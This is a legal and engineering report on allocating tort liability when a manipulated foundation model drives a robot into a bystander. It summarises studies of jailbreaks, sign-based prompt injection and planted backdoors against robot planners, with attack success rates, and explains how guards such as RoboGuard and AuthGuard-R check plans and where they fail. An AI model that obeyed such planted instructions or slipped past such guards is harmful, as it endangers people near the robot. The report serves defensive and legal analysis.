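# Allocating liability when a manipulated foundation model causes physical harm through a robot

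## How foundation models control robots, and the basic law of injury

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks, including planning or directing a robot's actions. Most robots at work today don't use one. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots at around 5 million, mostly machines that repeat a single job, such as spray-painting cars. It calls the more versatile AI-driven robots "glitchy", but their numbers are growing quickly. The paper cites a projection of about 82,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024.

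Unlike a spray-painting arm, a robot that takes its plans from a foundation model can be made to hurt someone by manipulating the model. Manipulating a model means deliberately causing it to act against its safety rules or its operator's wishes. In a jailbreak, a user's instructions get the model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, sees or hears, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone put into the model during training or modification and that a chosen trigger sets off. Researchers have already made robots take harmful actions in experiments by manipulating their models.

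When someone manipulates a foundation model and a robot injures a person outside a laboratory, the injured person can seek compensation from several companies as well as from the person who manipulated the model. American courts would decide who pays mostly under tort law, the civil law of compensation for injuries, whose main rules are far older than these machines. How the rules apply depends a good deal on engineering: what turned an instruction into a movement, whose computers ran the model, and who could change either.

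### From an instruction to a movement

In one common arrangement, a language model writes a plan and conventional robot software carries it out. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives SayCan as an early example. SayCan matched the actions a language model proposed against the skills the robot already had and could use in its surroundings. People can read the high-level decisions in such a system, but the system usually depends on skills that engineers defined in advance.

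A commercial version is Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google released on July 30, 2026. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), a robot builder streams video, audio or text to the model and gives it a list of tools it may call, such as a navigation interface or a second model that handles movement. The model works out the steps, calls the tools in turn, uses the video to judge whether each step succeeded, and retries any that failed. In Google's demonstration, it directs Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to fetch a snack. The model calls Spot's own interfaces for navigation and arm movement, which carry out the movements.

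A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands, without a written plan. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, says these models have two parts: a "backbone" that encodes the scene and the instruction, and an "action head" that converts the encoding into commands. The survey traces them back to RT-1, which divided continuous movements into numbered bins so that a network could predict them one at a time. RT-2 followed, using a model that was trained first on internet images and text, then on recordings of robots moving, and that output actions as if they were words. In all of these models, the robot's competence is stored in the weights, the numbers learned in training, rather than in a program that an engineer can read. This makes an accident harder to investigate, especially since a VLA may leave only images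 and motor commands, without the text that a planner produces.

Many current systems are hybrids. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) calls a single model that goes straight from instruction to movement "flat", and contrasts it with a hierarchy in which a planner directs lower-level VLAs. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) describes one such hierarchy. The planner outputs waypoints, each with a target position for the robot, a gripper setting and a duration. A smaller module turns each waypoint into a series of actions, the robot carries them out and observes the result, and the planner plans again. The lower module can usually draw on the images and the instruction as well as the plan, so ordinary training does not force it to follow the plan. A log showing a harmless plan therefore does not prove that the movement came from that plan.

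*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) traces how an instruction reaches a wheeled or tracked robot whose language model runs in another company's cloud. A person enters the instruction through an interface on a nearby server. Software on that server combines it with a description of the scene, stored information about the task and a set of safety rules, and sends everything to the model. The model returns a plan, an "orchestrator" program matches the plan to the robot's skills, and commands go to the robot over a wireless link. The paper finds that nothing in this design independently checks what the plan means between the user's words and the motors. A guard, which is a separate safety layer that checks a model's plan before the robot carries it out, would fill that gap.

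The planner itself can also provide some safety behaviour. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halted a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. This helps with accidental hazards but is less reassuring against manipulation, because the attacker is targeting the same component that is supposed to stop the robot.

Robots also make mistakes without an attacker. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot making 10,000 movements a day and acting as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Judging the state of a task is still hard even for strong models. When Google's engineers had ER 2 sort video frames into five bands of progress towards completing a task, it was right 57.4% of the time, which was better than the competing models they tested. Ordinary error and manipulation can cause the same collision but lead to different arguments in court,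 so someone has to find out which one caused it.

### Where the model runs, and what the developer can still do

A robot builder can reach a model through the developer's servers. The robot, or a computer near it, sends each request over the internet and gets an answer, while the developer keeps the weights. The developer can log and filter requests (within whatever privacy promises it has made), replace the model or tighten its safeguards for every customer at once, and close the account of a customer who misuses it. The robot builder can do none of this to the model, so Nagaraja and colleagues draw the cloud model outside the boundary of their robot system.

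A developer has little control over a model once others have downloaded its weights. Anyone with a copy can run it on private machines and fine-tune it (train it further on new data), which may strengthen or weaken its safety training. OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion parameters, is one of the open models in the *Weights or Skills?* survey. The developer of such a model cannot see users' requests, force anyone to update or recall the copies. Its influence comes almost entirely from how it trained, tested and documented the model before release, and from the licence terms it chose.

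There is also a middle position. In June 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a VLA that runs on the robot itself and needs no data network, together with a kit for adapting it. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the model's successor can learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Google offers the successor only to early-access partners, so it can choose who gets the model and bind them by contract, but a robot working offline need not send anything back for Google to inspect. ER 2, a model from the same family announced the same day, is available to any developer through Google's servers. How much control a developer keeps therefore depends on the particular product and its terms of access, and may differ between products from the same company.

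### The parties

This report refers to six parties. The developer trains the foundation model and makes it available. The integrator builds the model into a robot and sells the robot. The operator, a business or a private person, owns or runs the robot, and the user gives it instructions. The attacker manipulates the model, and the bystander gets hurt.

One person or company can fill more than one of these roles. A hospital porter who sends a robot to the pharmacy is a user acting for the operator. A stranger who uses spoken commands to make the same robot ram someone is both a user and the attacker. If the stranger instead causes the collision by taping a misleading sign to a wall, the stranger is still the attacker, but the user may be a porter who did nothing wrong.

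### The rules a court starts from

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law and varies by state. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) therefore starts from the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out the rules in general form. The definitions here are similarly general.

Negligence is injuring someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them. The injured person has to prove that failure. A hospital that had ignored three reports of its robots obeying strangers would find it much harder to defend a claim than one that had never heard of the problem.

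Strict product liability makes the seller of a defective product pay for injuries the defect causes, even if the seller was careful. Gabison and Xian note that the injured person can claim against anyone in the supply chain. A bystander who did not buy the product can generally sue too.

Product defects come in three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a fault that makes one unit depart from the maker's design, such as a badly fitted brake on a single robot. A design defect is a flaw in the design that every unit shares. Courts often look for one by comparing the product with a safer alternative. Gabison and Xian observe that the inquiry then starts to resemble negligence, despite the "strict" label. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate instruction or warning about a danger, as when an integrator never tells the hospital that the robot takes instructions from anyone within earshot.

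The injured person must also show that the defect or carelessness caused the injury. Something is usually a factual cause if the injury would not have happened without it. An injury can have several factual causes. For example, a collision may well happen only because an attacker's words were combined with a missing safeguard.

Scope of liability, which many courts still call proximate cause, limits responsibility to the kinds of harm that made the conduct or product dangerous. If the danger is that a heavy robot follows strangers' commands, injuries from a collision fall within that scope, but a mechanic's shoulder strain from lifting the wrecked robot into a van probably does not.

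It is uncertain whether strict liability applies to software. Strict liability attaches to products, while harm from a service usually leads to a negligence claim, and Gabison and Xian describe software as having features of both. The integrator in a robot case can hardly argue that it provided a service, because it sold a machine. A developer that sells a model's answers from a server can make that argument more easily. Even if the developer loses it, a court still has to decide whether the developer is liable as a component supplier, a company whose part goes into a finished product that someone else makes and sells.

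### The running case

This report uses the same hypothetical case throughout. A hospital runs delivery robots. The integrator built them on a general-purpose model that plans their actions and runs on the developer's servers. A visitor manipulates the model through a robot's speech interface, and the robot drives a loaded cart into a bystander. A court would award the bystander $2 million in damages for the injury.

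The hardware is fairly ordinary. WHYY's *'I'm mesmerized'* describes Moxi, a 300-pound robot that moves among patients and visitors to make deliveries to nurses at Christiana Hospital in Delaware. The closest real match for the software is a planner like ER 2 calling a robot's navigation interface.

The integrator has 10,000 of these robots in service, and each year one such injury occurs per 5,000 robots. Fifty integrators with similar fleets use the same model. All of these figures are invented. A real injury rate would be hard to find. After a delivery robot bumped a Philadelphia woman, she tried to find out who collects such complaints, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that no federal agency was keeping track. If every injury costs the same $2 million, the invented figures work out as follows.

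| Invented figures | One integrator | All 50 integrators |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in service | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Injuries a year | 2 | 100 |
| Damages a year | $4 million | $200 million |
| Damages per robot a year | $400 | $400 |

The right-hand column is the harm that passes through a single developer's model.

Five variants each change one part of the story:

- (A) The integrator downloaded the model's weights, fine-tuned them and runs the result itself. The developer's servers play no part.
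- (B) The developer sells the model specifically for use in robots, and its staff helped the integrator to build it into this one.
- (C) The hospital had switched off the guard.
- (D) Someone planted a sign where the robot's camera would pick it up, and the sign misled the model. The user had asked for a normal delivery and is innocent.
- (E) The weights carried a backdoor, and its trigger set off the collision.

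Some of this is close to current practice. Google already markets ER 2 for robots and publishes example code and prompts to help builders use it, which is at least half of variant B. An accident in Tallinn resembled variant D. On October 26, 2026, a Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a city bus braked sharply and hit it, and up to nine passengers were hurt. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that Starship attributed the misread signal to night-time lighting, the alignment of the traffic signals and an illuminated advertisement. Nobody is thought to have put the advertisement there to fool a robot, but someone could place one for that purpose.

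### What courts have decided so far

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided a case in which someone manipulated a foundation model and a robot then injured a person. There seems to be no decided injury case involving any delivery, hospital or humanoid robot, though a private settlement or unpublished ruling could easily go unnoticed. The available examples are pending lawsuits and at least one threatened lawsuit, and none is known to involve an attacker.

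The threatened suit concerns a crash in Jersey City on October 22, 2025. Conor Shannon says he was cycling home when a robot made by Avride darted into the bike lane. He went over the handlebars and suffered a concussion and a broken clavicle. According to the Miami Herald's *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee*, he intends to sue both Avride and Uber, which uses Avride's robots for deliveries. Avride's website had described collisions with people as "out of the question", and his lawyer will presumably want to present that statement to a jury. It is unclear whether Shannon has filed. Despite its headline, News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot ‘hit-and-run’* (2026) reports only that he had hired a lawyer to sue, and in mid-July *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reported that he was still planning to.

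The largest claim involves an older kind of robot. Peter Hinterdobler, a former Tesla technician, is suing Tesla and the robot maker Fanuc for $51 million, Manufacturing Dive reports, after the arm of an industrial robot he was helping to take apart struck him and knocked him unconscious. He was hurt at work, where workers' compensation, the no-fault insurance for workplace injuries, normally replaces an employee's right to sue the employer. That bar doesn't apply to a hospital visitor. The two delivery-robot class actions in CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* concern biometric privacy, not injuries.

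The closest pending suit is Trudy Perez's against Starship in Maricopa County, Arizona. Perez, then 73, was working as a parking attendant at Arizona State University on September 22, 2023, when a food delivery robot crossed in front of her. She walked behind it, and it reversed into her leg and knocked her down. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) reports that she is claiming strict product liability and negligence, and that her lawyers call the robot's self-driving software and sensors defective and unreasonably dangerous. She says she suffered a spinal fracture. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that the responding campus police officer noted a cut on her arm and recorded that the robot drove off and then reversed again.

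Arizona requires a human agent to monitor such robots and be able to take control of them. Josh Kolsrud, a lawyer, told KYMA that the state also requires at least $100,000 of insurance on each robot. That minimum would cover a twentieth of the damages in the running case. Perez has therefore sued an unnamed remote operator as well as the company. Her lawyers plead that the operator either failed to step in while she was walking nearby or steered the robot into her. Starship gave the police video from the robot, but her lawyers are evidently not yet sure whether a person or a program put the robot into reverse.

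## Establishing how the model was manipulated and who could have stopped it

In the running case, the parties will probably agree that the cart hit the bystander but disagree about why the robot drove there. A jailbreak, a prompt injection and a backdoor can all cause the same collision, but the instruction enters the system at a different point in each, and different companies have a chance to block it. A court can't sensibly divide the blame until it knows which of these happened, or whether the model made a mistake without being manipulated.

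### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak comes through the robot's ordinary interface. The visitor speaks, software turns the speech into text, and the model receives the text as a user's instruction. *From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026) points out that a jailbreak requires someone to interact with the robot while it is in use. An investigator can therefore look for a person, a time and perhaps a recording.

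In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used an automated attack called RoboPAIR to make robots, including a wheeled Clearpath Jackal and a Unitree Go2 robot dog, carry out harmful actions. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 96 papers on the security and privacy of such robots, credits RoboPAIR with the first jailbreaks of a commercially deployed robot. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) later used the attack on a real Jackal to try to make it do things such as hit a person or block an emergency exit. The attack succeeded every time when the robot had no safety guardrail.

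The model's safety training had some effect. In simulation, a planner built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, complied with 1.3% of the harmful requests researchers made directly and 92.3% of those reworked by RoboPAIR. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt, Mansouri and Brandão, 2024) found other models for household robots that accepted dangerous instructions in ordinary language, such as taking away a person's mobility aid. Whether a plain request would have been enough is worth checking early in an investigation, because if so, the companies will struggle to present the collision as the work of a skilled attacker.

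The developer could have blocked the visitor by training the model to refuse more reliably or by filtering the request on its servers. The integrator could have fitted a guard, or built the robot to take orders only from staff who had identified themselves. The hospital controls who gets near the robot and whether the guard stays on. In variant A, where the integrator runs its own modified copy of the model, the developer could have acted only before it released the weights.

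### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, the instruction arrives through a channel the integrator meant for observation. The attacker may have left hours earlier, and the user may have asked for nothing unusual. UC Santa Cruz's *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026) describes research led by Alvaro Cardenas and Cihang Xie in which text on signs, posters or other objects took over the decisions of autonomous systems. Variant D, the planted sign, is an attack of this kind.

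A team called BT6 gave a more alarming demonstration in August 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference in the United States. They made a Unitree Go2 robot behave aggressively using only what reached its built-in camera and microphone, according to a Russian trade report, *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026). The robot took its decisions from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER models, versions 1.6 and 2.0. In one test, its behaviour changed noticeably after the camera picked up a planted instruction to run up to a person and jump. The demonstration is evidence that the attack can work on a current model, but Antipov gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often it works.

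BT6 also looked through the robot's own software and found a skill named "attack_people" and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. If a robot like that hurt someone, the model's developer would want the court to hear about both, since neither came with the model.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) provides better figures. It tested whether instructions planted in what the model read as observations could change a robot's authorised task, using 240 trials on two models and no physical robot. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the planted instruction in 18.3% of trials with fixed attacks and 20.0% with attacks that adapted to its answers. For Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, the figures were 83.3% and 60.0%. An integrator choosing between these two models would be making a safety decision, even if nobody at the company recognised it as one.

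The integrator's other design choices matter too, especially when several robots work together. In a simulated robot team, *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) found that harmful actions could spread from the attacked robot to its teammates, depending on the order of tasks in their shared prompt. Giving each robot its own call to the model reduced the spread but didn't end it, because the robots still shared a memory.

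The integrator usually has the best chance of stopping a prompt injection, because it decides which inputs the robot treats as commands. The developer can train the model to treat text in a camera image only as information. Hospital staff can take down a strange sign, but they would have to know that a sign can be dangerous. Investigators should photograph the corridor quickly. Gong and colleagues note that attacks of this type depend on visibility, placement and viewing angle, so the sign's exact position is evidence.

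The base case is close to the line between these two kinds of attack. The attack is a jailbreak because the visitor counts as a user. If the integrator had meant only nurses to give orders, and the microphone passed along whatever anyone said nearby, the same words would look more like a prompt injection. The label depends on whether the integrator ever separated people entitled to command the robot from people within earshot, and that matters more than the label itself.

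### Backdoors

A backdoor is already in the model when the robot reaches the hospital. Whoever planted it may have no connection with the hospital, and whoever triggers it may not know it exists. *From Prompt to Physical Action* cites experiments in which a visual cue activated malicious behaviour in a robot, and others in which poisoning a small fraction of the training data planted a lasting trigger in a language model. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) cites Robo-Troj, a backdoor attack developed by an overlapping team at Binghamton University, as an example of a trigger making a kitchen robot's planner propose cutting a person's hands.

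Gong and colleagues report that backdoor attacks on these models achieve high success rates and barely affect ordinary performance, so normal testing is unlikely to reveal them. However, the attacker usually needs access to the weights and control over some part of training, which narrows the search. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, the likely entry points are the developer's data, staff and suppliers. For downloaded weights, they also include the integrator's fine-tuning and any third-party add-ons it used. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that builders typically fine-tune VLAs on recorded demonstrations from diverse and possibly unvetted sources.

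A guard can catch the actions a backdoor causes, but the backdoor stays in the model and can affect the next task. Only someone who controls the weights can remove it. If the developer's hosted model in the running case had a backdoor, all 500,000 robots would depend on the developer to find it.

### How RoboGuard checks a plan

A guard examines the plan, not its origin, so it can in principle stop all three kinds of manipulation. Whether a robot without a guard is legally defective will depend heavily on what guards could do at the time. Ravichandran and colleagues built and tested a guard called RoboGuard, which works in four steps.

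1. Before the robot starts work, its designer writes safety rules in plain language, such as "do not harm humans", and lists the functions that the planner can call, such as going to a named place.
2. As the robot moves about, it keeps a map of the places, objects and people it has found, and of which places connect. RoboGuard gives this map to a second language model, which never receives the user's words, so a visitor can't talk it round.
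3. The second model reasons through the rules one at a time and turns each into a precise constraint for those surroundings. The rule against harming humans might become a ban on driving to the spot where a visitor is standing. The whole requirement is φ_safe = φ⁽¹⁾ ∧ φ⁽²⁾ ∧ … ∧ φ⁽ⁿ⁾, where each φ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the constraint from one rule and ∧ means "and".
4. A conventional program translates the planner's proposal into the same logical notation and follows it action by action. If the plan meets every constraint, it goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that does meet them.

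Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the fourth step always yields a plan that satisfies φ_safe, whatever the planner proposed. The proof does not cover the third step, so if the second model writes the wrong constraints, the program will enforce them.

For the main test, the researchers chose seven harmful behaviours, including knocking a shelf onto a bystander, searching for a weapon, and colliding with a person. They phrased each in ten ways and ran all 70 requests in three kinds of simulated environments, for a total of 210 trials per type of attack. GPT-4o served as both the planner and the second model.

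| Attack in simulation | Unsafe plans carried out without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans carried out with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request made directly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request set in a jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, with full knowledge of the guard's workings | Not measured | 5.2% |

In the RoboPAIR figures, the guard stopped about 39 of every 40 attacks that would otherwise have worked. If a hospital robot had no guard, similar figures would help the bystander argue that the lack of one was a factual cause of the injury. However, these figures come from one planner and one set of harms, and both models are now old. The result could differ with newer systems, since a newer model might write better constraints and a newer attacker might be better at getting around them.

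On the real Jackal, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests. In one of these trials, the robot had not yet found a person to hit, so RoboGuard let it explore. Once a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard produced a constraint that kept the robot away. It also allowed all ten safe tasks, both in simulation and on the robot, but ten tasks are too few to show how often it would interrupt deliveries in a busy hospital.

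The guard's setup matters almost as much as having a guard. In the office-building simulations, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the guard's model reasoned step by step, 12.8% when it did not, and 25.7% when its answers were also made more random. An integrator that removed the reasoning to save time or money could truthfully say its robot had a guard, yet the robot would carry out about three times as many unsafe plans.

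RoboGuard tended to fail where a rule depended on the order of events or on a subtle fact, such as that a hammer can be a weapon. It also needs an accurate map, and an attacker who corrupts the robot's perception can undermine it. Ravichandran and colleagues add that their logical notation may not suit cases where the physics of motion is critical to safety. The running case may well be one of them. A hospital robot has to pass people all day, so a ban on going near anyone would make it useless, and the danger depends largely on how fast a loaded cart is moving and how soon it can stop.

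### How PROTEA looks for harm spread across a plan

Some plans are harmful even though each action in them looks innocent. Altaweel and colleagues give the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, carries the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, with plenty of unrelated housework in between. Their defence, PROTEA, uses a language model as a judge. PROTEA first discards every object that the plan doesn't involve. It then gives the judge one action at a time, with the current state of the remaining objects and a history of the robot's actions. If the judge finds the action malicious, the robot stops. Otherwise, a second call to the model predicts how the action would change the surroundings, and PROTEA checks the next action.

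To test PROTEA, the team inserted harmful behaviour from a collection of 91 examples into 750 ordinary household plans, sometimes in one block and sometimes scattered among harmless steps. Six language models took turns as the judge, and the team measured how many harmful plans each one caught and how many of its alarms were correct. The results aren't directly comparable with RoboGuard's because the experiment did not measure how many unsafe plans a robot carried out with and without PROTEA.

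Detection depended heavily on which model acted as judge. When each model read the whole plan once, without PROTEA's extra machinery, Grok-3-mini caught 95.5% of the harmful plans and Phi-4 caught 50.7%. PROTEA helped the weaker judges, particularly on plans with scattered steps, but mostly made the stronger ones worse. With PROTEA, Grok-3-mini caught about as many harmful plans as before, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 92.9% to 68.9% because it started to treat odd or wasteful actions as malicious. In a hospital, where nearly every plan is harmless, an even larger share of its alarms would be false. Staff who get tired of a robot stopping for no reason may switch the guard off, as the hospital did in variant C.

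The judges found it hardest to notice a robot throwing away something important, such as keys or a phone. The six categories of harm were fire, electrical hazards, property damage, harm to animals, lost items and poisoning. More importantly for the running case, none covers driving into someone, so the results can't establish that PROTEA would have saved the bystander.

### How AuthGuard-R checks who gave the order

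Chepuri and Srivastava consider a hospital robot that might follow a notice on the wall to the wrong nurses' station by a safe route. A guard that checks only for danger would allow the trip. Their system, AuthGuard-R, checks whether somebody with authority approved each action.

A staff member first makes a request, and software turns it into a structured mission listing the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, any numerical limits, and an expiry time. The staff member confirms the mission and signs it with a cryptographic key. The planner then proposes actions as usual. Other software puts each action into a standard form and labels where its details came from, such as the operator or the camera. A fixed program with no language model verifies the signature, the expiry time and the robot's identity, and checks that the action falls within the mission. The planner can use text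 on a sign, but that text can't change the signed destination. A separate check covers physical safety, and the robot moves only if both checks pass.

The researchers first tested 11 actions that were physically safe but unauthorised. A safety check on its own let all 11 through. Adding AuthGuard-R blocked all of them while still allowing all seven legitimate actions. In the 240 trials with live models, the planners proposed 109 unauthorised actions, and AuthGuard-R rejected every one. These tests counted unauthorised actions, not injuries, and the team has not yet connected the system to a simulator or a robot.

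AuthGuard-R enforces whatever the mission contains, including any mistakes. In an early trial it accepted a return to base that it should have refused, because nobody had specified that the battery must be low. It could also approve an action in the wrong room if the robot had misjudged its own position. It does not protect against an authorised operator who signs a harmful mission.

In the running case, the visitor has no key, so an order to go and find the bystander would fail. But if the robot were already making a genuine delivery along the same corridor, driving down it would be within the mission, and the bystander's safety would depend on a speed limit in the mission or on the separate safety check.

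All three systems still have difficulty detecting harmful missions made up of individually safe actions. Gong and colleagues describe an attack called Blindfold that builds its plans entirely from actions that look benign one by one. RoboGuard can express rules about sequences, but sequences are among the things it tended to miss. PROTEA keeps a history to catch such plans, and its success depends on the judge. AuthGuard-R would stop such a plan if any step fell outside the mission. If an authorised person had signed the whole plan, every step would pass, and the accompanying safety check considers only one action at a time.

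All three also need a list of actions to inspect, which a VLA without a planner doesn't provide. Gong and colleagues mention a filter that checks a VLA's internal calculations for signs of danger, but an integrator that rents the model through the developer's servers normally can't see those calculations, so the developer may be the only party able to install the filter. Speed is a further constraint. Li and colleagues note that a correct safety decision can come too late when a robot must react within milliseconds.

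### The evidence an investigator needs

An investigation first has to rule out an attack on the robot that didn't manipulate the model at all. Gong and colleagues describe an attack on a robot vacuum cleaner in which the model worked properly, but an intruder on the network replaced its safe answers with unsafe motor commands. Some attacks do both. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk published by the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club (CCC), the speakers jailbroke the model on a Unitree humanoid and combined that with a flaw in a cloud service to take complete control of the robot. The model's developer might be responsible for its weakness to jailbreaking, but whoever ran the cloud service is responsible for the flaw in it.

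To tell these possibilities apart, an investigator needs several records from the minutes before the collision, and some from much earlier.

- **Model version.** A developer can update a hosted model at any time, so tests on next month's version may prove nothing. For downloaded weights, comparing the file on the robot with the developer's original shows whether someone changed it.
- **Prompts.** The investigator needs everything the model received, including the integrator's standing instructions and any text from the camera or microphone, with a note of where each part came from. This is the best evidence for separating a jailbreak from a prompt injection.
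- **Sensor records.** Video and sound can reveal the planted sign in variant D. The robot's map shows whether a guard had any way of knowing that the bystander was there.
- **Guard decisions.** These show whether the guard was running, what constraints it applied and whether it approved the plan. In variant C, they should also show when the hospital switched it off.
- **Update history.** A list of who changed the model, the robot's software or the guard, and when, is the main way to trace a backdoor. It may also show that a company had a fix and didn't install it.

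The records should also include the motor commands, since a robot's movement doesn't always follow its plan. It also helps to have both the developer's and the robot's copies of the same exchange. If the developer's server sent a harmless plan and the robot received a dangerous one, somebody changed it in transit.

Current robots often lack unified records of where their components came from, histories of model updates, and traces of what the system did while running, Gong and colleagues conclude in a survey of papers up to June 2026. They add that after an accident it may be hard to identify where the failure began and who should bear responsibility. The survey is based on research literature rather than inspections of robots on sale, so it doesn't establish what proportion of commercial products have this problem. Still, its conclusion is consistent with the Arizona suit against Starship,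 in which it is unclear what made the robot reverse.

Missing records hurt the injured bystander most, because the bystander has to prove the claim. A court can order the companies to hand over their records, but not records they never made. Careful companies can also lose out, since an integrator whose guard worked properly may be unable to prove it, and a developer whose model returned a safe plan may have trouble shifting the blame to the network. A careless company can benefit from having kept no records unless the law counts their absence against it.

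Good logs have a cost in privacy, particularly in a hospital, where a robot's camera and microphone will pick up patients. They also tend to be in the hands of the companies that the bystander is suing. AuthGuard-R's log addresses the second problem by making later changes detectable. Each entry includes a digest, a short code calculated from that entry and the digest before it:

Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

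Here Lᵢ is the new digest, H is the function that calculates it, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. If someone alters an old entry, every later digest changes. To prevent a company from replacing the entire log, the system regularly signs the latest digest or deposits it with a separate trusted service. Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that this can't prove that the system recorded every event. They recommend encrypting sensitive entries and keeping only the evidence that an investigation would need.

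### Who was best placed to prevent it

For most attacks on a robot like the hospital's, the integrator is best placed to stop the manipulation. It has the robot's map and the list of what the robot can do, both of which a guard needs. The developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know whether the model's answer will move a cart or fill in a spreadsheet. Safety training alone also did badly in the RoboPAIR tests, while an external guard did well. But the developer can protect the robots of all 50 integrators with one improvement to a hosted model. In variant B, where the developer's staff helped to build the robot, the developer also has much of the integrator's knowledge, so the case for expecting more of it is stronger.

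The table applies this reasoning to each kind of manipulation. It is a judgment about engineering, and a court may divide legal responsibility differently.

| Manipulation | Where the instruction enters | Party best placed to prevent it | Who else could have blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of a hosted model (base case) | The robot's speech or text interface | Integrator, by limiting who can give orders and fitting a guard | Developer, through safety training and filters; operator, by supervising access |
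| Jailbreak of downloaded weights (variant A) | The same interface | Integrator, which controls both the model and the robot | Developer, only before release |
| Jailbreak with the guard switched off (variant C) | The same interface | Operator, by leaving the guard on | Integrator, by making the guard hard to disable; developer, through safety training and filters |
| Prompt injection (variant D) | The camera, microphone or documents the model reads | Integrator, by deciding which inputs can change a task | Developer, through training; operator, by checking the surroundings |
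| Backdoor planted before the developer releases or hosts the model (variant E) | The developer's training data or process | Developer | Integrator, with a guard that catches the resulting plan |
| Backdoor planted during fine-tuning or through an add-on (variant E) | The integrator's data or a supplier's file | Integrator, by vetting both | The add-on's supplier |

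## Deciding whether the model's developer is liable as a component supplier

The bystander will almost certainly sue the integrator, which sold the robot and was usually best placed to stop the manipulation. The developer is a less obvious defendant because it supplied only the model's outputs, sent from a server, and may never have heard of the hospital. To hold the developer strictly liable, the bystander has to show that a model is a product and that the developer is responsible for it even though another company built it into something else.

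### Whether a model is a product

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the status of software as unsettled, though several recent decisions have gone against software companies. Developers tend to argue that a model isn't a physical thing, that they provide a service, and that a model's output is speech.

The argument from tangibility starts with the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, also count when their distribution and use are sufficiently similar to those of tangible personal property. A model's weights are a file of numbers, and the customer of a hosted model never receives that file.

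Some courts now look at what the software does. Johnson's *From Dolls to Downloads* (2025) describes how a federal court in California examined social media platforms feature by feature, asking whether each feature was more like tangible property or more like ideas and expression. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, reports that judges ask whether a digital feature functions as a safety mechanism, a control system or a product component. A robot's planner is a control system, so this approach should favour the bystander.

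In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Lyft driver hit the plaintiff, who claimed that the design of Lyft's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app rather than the ideas it conveyed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida relied on that ruling when deciding whether a chatbot app was a product.

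The service argument is stronger for a hosted model than for almost any other software, because the developer runs the computers, changes the model when it likes and charges for access. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) also point out in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* that courts treated software as a service for decades. But the developer in the running case supplies one model to 50 integrators, which looks much like mass production. The *Non-Product Defense Case Library*, an anonymous collection of legal notes, includes the argument that mass-market models resemble off-the-shelf products while customised ones may resemble services. If a court accepted that distinction, it would produce an odd result in variant B. The more the developer's staff tailored the model to the robot, the stronger the developer's claim to have provided a service would be, even though it would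 also be more involved in the robot's design.

The speech argument is the hardest of the three to apply to robots. Courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher strictly liable after two readers relied on its mushroom guide and ate poisonous mushrooms. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had held to be products, and suggested that software that fails to do its intended job might also be a product.

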